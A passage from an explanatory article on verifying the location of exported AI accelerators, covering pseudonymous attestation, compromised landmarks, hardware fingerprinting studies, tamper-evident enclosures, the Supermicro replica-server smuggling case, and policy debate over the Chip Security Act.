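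Linkable pseudonyms are a more practical remedy. The chip still doesn't reveal its identity, but it has to use the same pseudonym whenever it signs within a given period. The landmark first derives a public number from the date. The chip raises this number to the power of its secret, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number, and sends the result as its pseudonym for the day. It also sends a proof that it used a secret approved by the manufacturer, without revealing the secret. Here is a toy example with the prime number 23:

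| Day | Public number | Pseudonym of chip with secret 3 | Pseudonym of chip with secret 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 18 | 12 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 16 | 8 |

On Monday the first chip calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. If it also signs for a second chip that day, the landmark receives 18 again, which shows that only one chip has answered. On Tuesday the pseudonym changes to 16. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody can work out the secret from the pseudonym or tell that Monday's 18 and Tuesday's 16 belong to the same chip.

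The company in the example would now have one pseudonym a day instead of the 1,001 expected from the registry. But the landmark must be able to link all of a chip's replies from the same day, which anonymous attestation was partly meant to prevent. The regulator also learns how many chips answered, and a longer pseudonym period would let it follow each chip for longer.

Giving every landmark its own public number would improve privacy, because nobody could link a chip's replies to different landmarks. But a chip in Singapore could then count as two chips by answering a landmark there under one pseudonym and a landmark across the strait in Johor under another. Landmarks close enough for one chip to satisfy both therefore need to use the same number and compare pseudonyms.

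Even then, the regulator would know that chips were missing, but not which ones or who had bought them. It could put each buyer's chips in a separate group, but then every signature would identify the buyer. For export controls, the simplest course is to use individual keys and restrict who can see the results. If the regulator chooses pseudonyms instead, an extracted secret does less damage than it would in an unlinkable scheme, because a decoy that holds it can add only one chip to the count.

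### Landmarks that lie

An owner who controls a landmark needs neither extracted keys nor borrowed signatures, because the landmark can report a false time for the diverted chip. It can do the same for every other chip it checks, so breaking into one landmark could be more useful than extracting thousands of keys.

Brass and Aarne's IAPS report suggests that false reports from a landmark may be more reliable for an attacker than tampering with the network, because the attacker doesn't have to allow for congestion or routing delays. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the estimated location shifted by about 700 km when a third of the landmarks gave false reports. That would be more than enough to make a chip in Qingdao appear to be in Seoul, 600 km away, but not enough to make one in Hainan appear to be in Singapore.

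That figure applies to a system that combines many measurements into an estimated position. If a system clears a chip after one quick reply, an attacker needs to compromise only one landmark near the claimed location. Brass and Aarne expect parts of East Asia to have only one landmark per major city, so there may be no other landmark close enough to contradict the compromised one.

Requiring quick replies to two landmarks would stop an attacker who controlled only one, but an honest chip would fail whenever either was unavailable. Requiring quick replies to any two of three landmarks would be better. If an honest chip passes each check 99% of the time and failures are independent, it passes two out of two checks 98% of the time, but at least two out of three 99.97% of the time. The extra servers would be cheap. Brass and Aarne very tentatively estimate that each one would cost $1,500 to $3,000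 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so two more in a city would cost at most $13,000 a year after installation.

The three landmarks should not share an operator, a building or an administrator's password, because an attacker who compromised one would then probably get the others too. Brass and Aarne recommend locking the servers in caged racks and removing all unneeded software. Keeping landmarks out of an adversary's reach is harder, because some need to be near borders.

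An attacker might also predict the landmark's challenges instead of tampering with its clock. If a compromised random-number generator let the owner predict the next challenge, the chip in Shenzhen could sign it in advance and send the signature to a server in Singapore, which would return the signature as soon as the real challenge arrived. The landmark would measure the time correctly, the signature would be genuine, and an auditor would find nothing wrong in the records. Building each challenge from random numbers supplied by two independent organisations could prevent this, because an attacker would have to predict both.

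## Replies to key extraction: hardware fingerprints, sealed enclosures and inspections

A copied key works on any computer because it is only a number. In 2026, two pairs of researchers proposed recognising a chip by its physical irregularities instead. Even chips of the same model differ slightly when they leave the factory, and a measurement of those differences is called a hardware fingerprint.

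### A race between processor cores

In May 2026, Tee and Happel ran a repeated test on an Nvidia H200, which has 132 blocks of processor cores. In each round, one thread from every block tries to read a shared counter and add 1 to it, and the first thread to reach the counter reads the lowest number. The order depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences, so over many rounds the numbers form a pattern typical of that chip.

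Here is a toy example with four blocks and one round. The verifier compares two runs by adding up the differences between their numbers for each block.

| Run | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Distance from registered run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A, registered | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chip A, run again | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Chip B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Chip A's second run isn't identical to its first, but it is closer than chip B's.

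To prevent replay, the landmark sends a random number, called the seed, that sets which thread in each block takes part and how long it waits before starting. Different seeds produce different fingerprints, as Tee and Happel confirmed on eight GPUs with 16 seeds. Before selling each chip, the manufacturer would run the race with many seeds and record the results. The landmark would later use each seed only once.

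For their main test, Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran the race ten times per GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's records and the other two as replies to a later check. The closest record belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they let a GPU run the race twice and used the better match, this rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 98.5%.

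Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of a national fleet. In a fleet of 10,000, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 120 mistakes each time the landmark checked every chip, and the rate would probably rise because there would be more chips to mistake for one another. Tee and Happel expect that larger fleets would need more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after shipping, a restart or a change in temperature, and an exported chip goes through all three before its first check.

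Registration would also occupy each chip for almost 12 hours before sale, assuming eight runs per seed and enough seeds for one check a day over five years. The chip would then have a limited supply of answers, like Kent's tag with its string of secret bits. Unlike a list of public keys, which a regulator can safely publish, the registry would be a valuable target, because a thief could load the stolen seeds and fingerprints onto a decoy.

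### Timing a run of almost three seconds

Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark has to time the whole run. Otherwise a server in Singapore could forward the seed to Shenzhen and wait for the real chip to run the race.

Each millisecond of timing slack hides about 100 km of fibre relay, so a run time that varied by 10 milliseconds, or a run sped up by that much, would hide about 1,000 km. Ten milliseconds is only about a third of 1% of the run. A signal takes 26 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back through fibre, so an owner who made the run 0.9% faster could return the fingerprint on time. An owner who made it 7% faster could put the chip on the opposite side of the Earth.

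Tee and Happel acknowledge that an inconsistent run time, overclocking or more efficient code could defeat the timing. They don't report how much the run time varied or how much anyone could shorten it. For example, an owner might be able to skip the program's initial warm-up by keeping the chip busy. As it stands, the method can help identify a chip but gives almost no information about its location.

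A shorter race would help. A landmark in Singapore allows for about 13 milliseconds of slack in total, so if an owner could speed up the race by 10%, it would have to last less than 130 milliseconds. That is about 1/22 the length of the version Tee and Happel tested. A race that short would have far fewer rounds, and nobody has shown that it would still produce a reliable fingerprint.

The scheme also works only if nobody can simulate the chip quickly enough. An owner has the chip for years and could train a model on as many seeds and fingerprints as it liked. In 2010, Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues showed that machine learning could predict the answers of several types of circuit that engineers had designed to be unpredictable and unique to each chip. A race across a whole GPU may be harder to predict than those circuits, but the model wouldn't have to be perfect. The real chip's answers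 vary from run to run, so the landmark has to accept near matches.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting functions, so that an owner who had learned to imitate one could still be caught by another. This is sensible, but the manufacturer would have to run all the functions before selling the chip and keep some of them secret. If a function were invented later, there would be no records to compare its results with unless an inspector registered the chip again on site.

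### A latency map and an open port

GPUs also differ in how long each block of cores takes to read from each part of memory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a map of these delays as a fingerprint. The method is meant for a customer who rents a GPU and suspects that the provider has substituted a cheaper one or lied about which country it is in. The customer can run a program on the GPU but can't see its serial number or request a signature from it.

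The map is very steady. On a GPU kept fully loaded for six hours, a block's average delay typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, out of about 350. The map also shows which GPU model the customer is using. Nvidia's B200, for instance, has two pieces of silicon in one package, and reading from memory on the other piece takes about 30 cycles longer.

But Alpay and Alpay tested only five GPUs, each of a different model. Their program distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, even after they removed differences in overall speed. A smuggler would leave behind a decoy of the same model, and for that case Alpay and Alpay rely on other researchers' earlier work.

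They located the GPUs by timing replies over the public internet. Their first attempt used 30 landmarks to check a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia. The smallest circle that could contain the machine had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. For the B200 they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices hosted by volunteers. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, they discarded one because its time was physically impossible for its registered position. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre, and the nearest had received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. They placed an older V100, which had no landmark so close to it, within 270 km of its claimed site.

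Alpay and Alpay recognise that a proxy near the landmarks could relay messages for a distant GPU. They write that "the fingerprint closes that gap", because the proxy can't reproduce the delays of the registered GPU. But the 0.79 milliseconds is the time the host computer took to answer on an open network port, which a host can do without involving its GPU. A separate program produced the map of the GPU's delays. The fingerprint would close the gap if the landmarks had timed a reply containing it.

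A certificate joins the two with hashes. These can show that nobody has altered the evidence since, but not that both parts came from the same place. A proxy at the claimed data centre could answer the timed connections while a GPU in Shenzhen ran the program and sent its map to the proxy. The certificate would then combine the proxy's location with the GPU's identity. The same gap lets a CPU answer pings on behalf of a distant accelerator.

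Timing the map would not solve the problem, because a full map of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds. The map is also supposed to be the same every time, so a provider could record it and replay it with a little noise added. Alpay and Alpay did not test a proxy or any other adversary, and they say their guarantee is not tamper-proof. The method is much better suited to a customer checking an ordinary cloud provider than to a regulator checking a smuggler.

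### Enclosures that erase the key

Another approach keeps the key but makes it much harder to steal. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Their design puts the accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors the accelerator's use. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, it destroys the secrets inside.

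Banks have used sealed hardware modules for decades to protect the keys behind cards and PINs. In a typical module, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the circuit board. A drill or blade that gets through the mesh breaks a wire or makes two of them touch, and a monitoring circuit then erases the memory that holds the key. IBM's 4758 module, from the late 1990s, also reacted to extreme cold, because very cold memory chips can retain their contents for a while after losing power.

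The key has to be in memory that the module can erase, but Nvidia's identity key stays in the silicon when the power is off. An enclosure would need its own key, and a battery to run the alarm while the chip was in a crate. In 2018 Vincent Immler and colleagues demonstrated a foil envelope that needs no battery. The module calculates its key from the electrical properties of the foil each time it starts, so a hole in the foil changes the key.

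These devices have a good but imperfect record. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, then at Cambridge, used about $1,000 of equipment to extract keys from an IBM 4758 without touching its enclosure, by exploiting a flaw in the commands that the bank's software used. In 2008 Drimer, Murdoch and Ross Anderson used a bent paperclip to tap the card data inside a British payment terminal, because the mesh didn't cover the wire that carried it. An enclosure would make it much harder to insert a board between a processor and its memory, as the TEE.fail researchers did, but it wouldn't protect against a software flaw like the one in AMD's Milan processors.

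An accelerator is also harder to seal than a bank's module. An H200 gives off up to 700 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let coolant or metal through without leaving a gap for a probe. Fast data cables have to pass through it too. False alarms would be expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand erased its key by mistake each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose the use of 100 a year until somebody replaced their keys. The 2025 FlexHEG proposal describes a design but reports no finished enclosure around an accelerator and no attempt to break into one. Happel works at TamperSec, a company that develops tamper protection for AI hardware.

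A sealed enclosure is more useful for a location check if it contains both the accelerator and the component that answers the landmark. If it contained only that component, the owner could leave the enclosure in Singapore and take the accelerator to Shenzhen. If it contained both, the owner could still break it open in Shenzhen and use the accelerator, if the accelerator worked without the key. But breaking the enclosure would destroy the key, so the landmark would receive no more replies and the regulator would have a reason to send an inspector.

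### Thousands of dummy servers

An inspector needs no secret key to count servers, but the Supermicro case shows how smugglers can prepare for a visit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of replica servers in warehouses rented by the Southeast Asian company that had supposedly bought the real ones. They allegedly used the replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, then reused some for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer", and another man preparing for that inspection. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them onto the replicas and their boxes.

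Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, still denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

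A replica server is a physical decoy with the right label but no key. Inspectors can expose it by switching it on. A laptop loaded with an extracted key can sign correctly, but it looks nothing like an accelerator. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether equipment works, use serial numbers only for a first screening, and then request a cryptographic signature from a running chip.

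A smuggler who had extracted the keys could put a small computer inside each replica to produce the signatures. To detect this, an inspector could give the server a heavy computing job that only a real accelerator could finish in time. The inspector would first have to unplug the network cable so that the server couldn't pass the job to an accelerator in China. Isolation works here because the inspector is next to the machine. Bengio and colleagues likewise proposed isolating a card by locking it in a Faraday cage.

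It would also make the fingerprints more useful. Once the server is offline, a relay would need a hidden radio or cable, so it would no longer matter that the race takes 2.9 seconds. Tee and Happel's method could then help confirm that the accelerator in the rack is the one the manufacturer registered, even if somebody has copied its key.

Inspectors can test a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner has sent a tenth of its chips to China, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 18%, and the inspector would need to test about 300 for a 95% chance. The inspector has to choose the chips, and the owner shouldn't know the choice in advance.

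An owner who knew the date of a visit could borrow genuine servers or build replicas beforehand, so surprise matters for the visit as well. Rehman points out that the committee's version of the Chip Security Act lists "periodic" on-site audits as one acceptable security mechanism but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice.

Avellar and Grunewald consider inspections highly effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for risky exports. They discuss a cheaper alternative in which an employee films the data centre while an auditor tells them which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code. These requests guard against an owner who might show a recording or an AI-generated video instead. They also warn against relying only on visits to known sites, because the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on such inspections in the 1980s and failed to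 detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

Who inspects also matters. The August 2025 audit by the manufacturer was supposed to protect against diversion, but prosecutors accuse a member of the manufacturer's board of taking part in the scheme. McGuire argues in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the December 2026 congressional hearings on Nvidia showed the risks of leaving export enforcement to private companies. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

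### Sending a chip back at short notice

A regulator could ask the owner to send in a few chips instead of visiting them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a proposal in which the Commerce Department would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine each chip and return it. If a chip arrived late or showed signs of tampering, the regulator would investigate.

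Avellar and Grunewald don't expect this to be much of a burden, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. The Commerce Department could also lend the owner a spare. But in newer products that mount several chips on one board, the owner might have to send the whole board.

The main weakness is the deadline. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a well-organised owner could bring back one chip in a suitcase with most of a day to spare. Requiring the owner to use a well-known courier wouldn't help, because the courier's records wouldn't show where the chip had been before the owner handed over the parcel. It would be harder to remove 20 chips from running servers and bring them all back through customs at once, and to do it again a month later. A shorter deadline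 would also help, but honest owners would miss it more often.

Avellar and Grunewald rate both return requests and on-site inspections as highly effective. But Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report, says in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* that mail-in and video inspections fall short on security. CSET judged that only timed replies and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, its four criteria.

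### Whether an imperfect check is worth having

All of these methods can be evaded, but Brass and Aarne argued in a 2024 IAPS report that a timed check would be harder to fake than GPS, precise enough for export enforcement and fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check that makes evasion more expensive can be useful even if some smugglers still succeed. AI Frontiers adds that an early warning would help officials decide where to send their few investigators.

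CSET, more cautiously, expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling those costs would deter. He and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This is strong evidence that timed replies are the better choice against ordinary smugglers. But if every smuggler had copied the keys, timed replies would detect nothing and inspections would detect more chips per dollar, so the result depends on how many smugglers can copy them.

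The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports. Its complaint that the tracking mandates are untested has some merit. Engineers have shown that the timing works on real chips, but a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how well the system would resist an owner trying to defeat it. The association's doubts about feasibility are less convincing, because Nvidia already has a location service and, according to Bill Foster, told him privately that it could meet the requirements. CSET suggests letting companies choose their own methods for a trial period before the government makes any of them compulsory, which would provide some of the missing tests.

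Mark Dalton makes a different objection in the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*. He argues that location checks would create two new targets for hackers: the network of landmarks, which CSET estimates would need 39 to 500 servers, and the protected part of the chip that holds its keys, which would need a new way to communicate. CSET favours adding the location check through firmware, because signing with ordinary software is less secure and new hardware would not help with chips already in use. Dalton calls firmware the least bad of the three options.

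The concern about the chip is reasonable, because a bug in new firmware could expose the key that the location check relies on. But the chip doesn't need its own network connection. The host already passes it requests for signatures, and a location check could use the same route with one additional, very simple command. The danger from an attack on the landmarks depends on how missing replies are handled. If hackers took the landmarks offline, a regulator who treats a missing reply as a reason to ask questions would temporarily have many more cases to follow up. If chips shut themselves down without a reply, the same attack could stop data centres around the world.

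Joseph Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press) that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. He is right that a location check can't distinguish the two, since the GPU would reply equally quickly in either case. The government has to deal with remote use separately. McGuire reports that a rule issued in November 2026 bars China from renting large quantities of the AI chips it isn't allowed to buy. That rule does nothing about chips physically moved to China, which is the problem location checks address.

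There is a good case for using an imperfect check against most smugglers. It costs little compared with the chips, and it would force a shell company to pay for a private line or find somebody who could extract keys. The benefit could disappear if regulators trusted the results too much. If inspectors visited only owners whose chips had failed the check, they would never visit the owner of a decoy that passes the check with a copied key. Some random inspections therefore have to go to owners whose chips have always passed.
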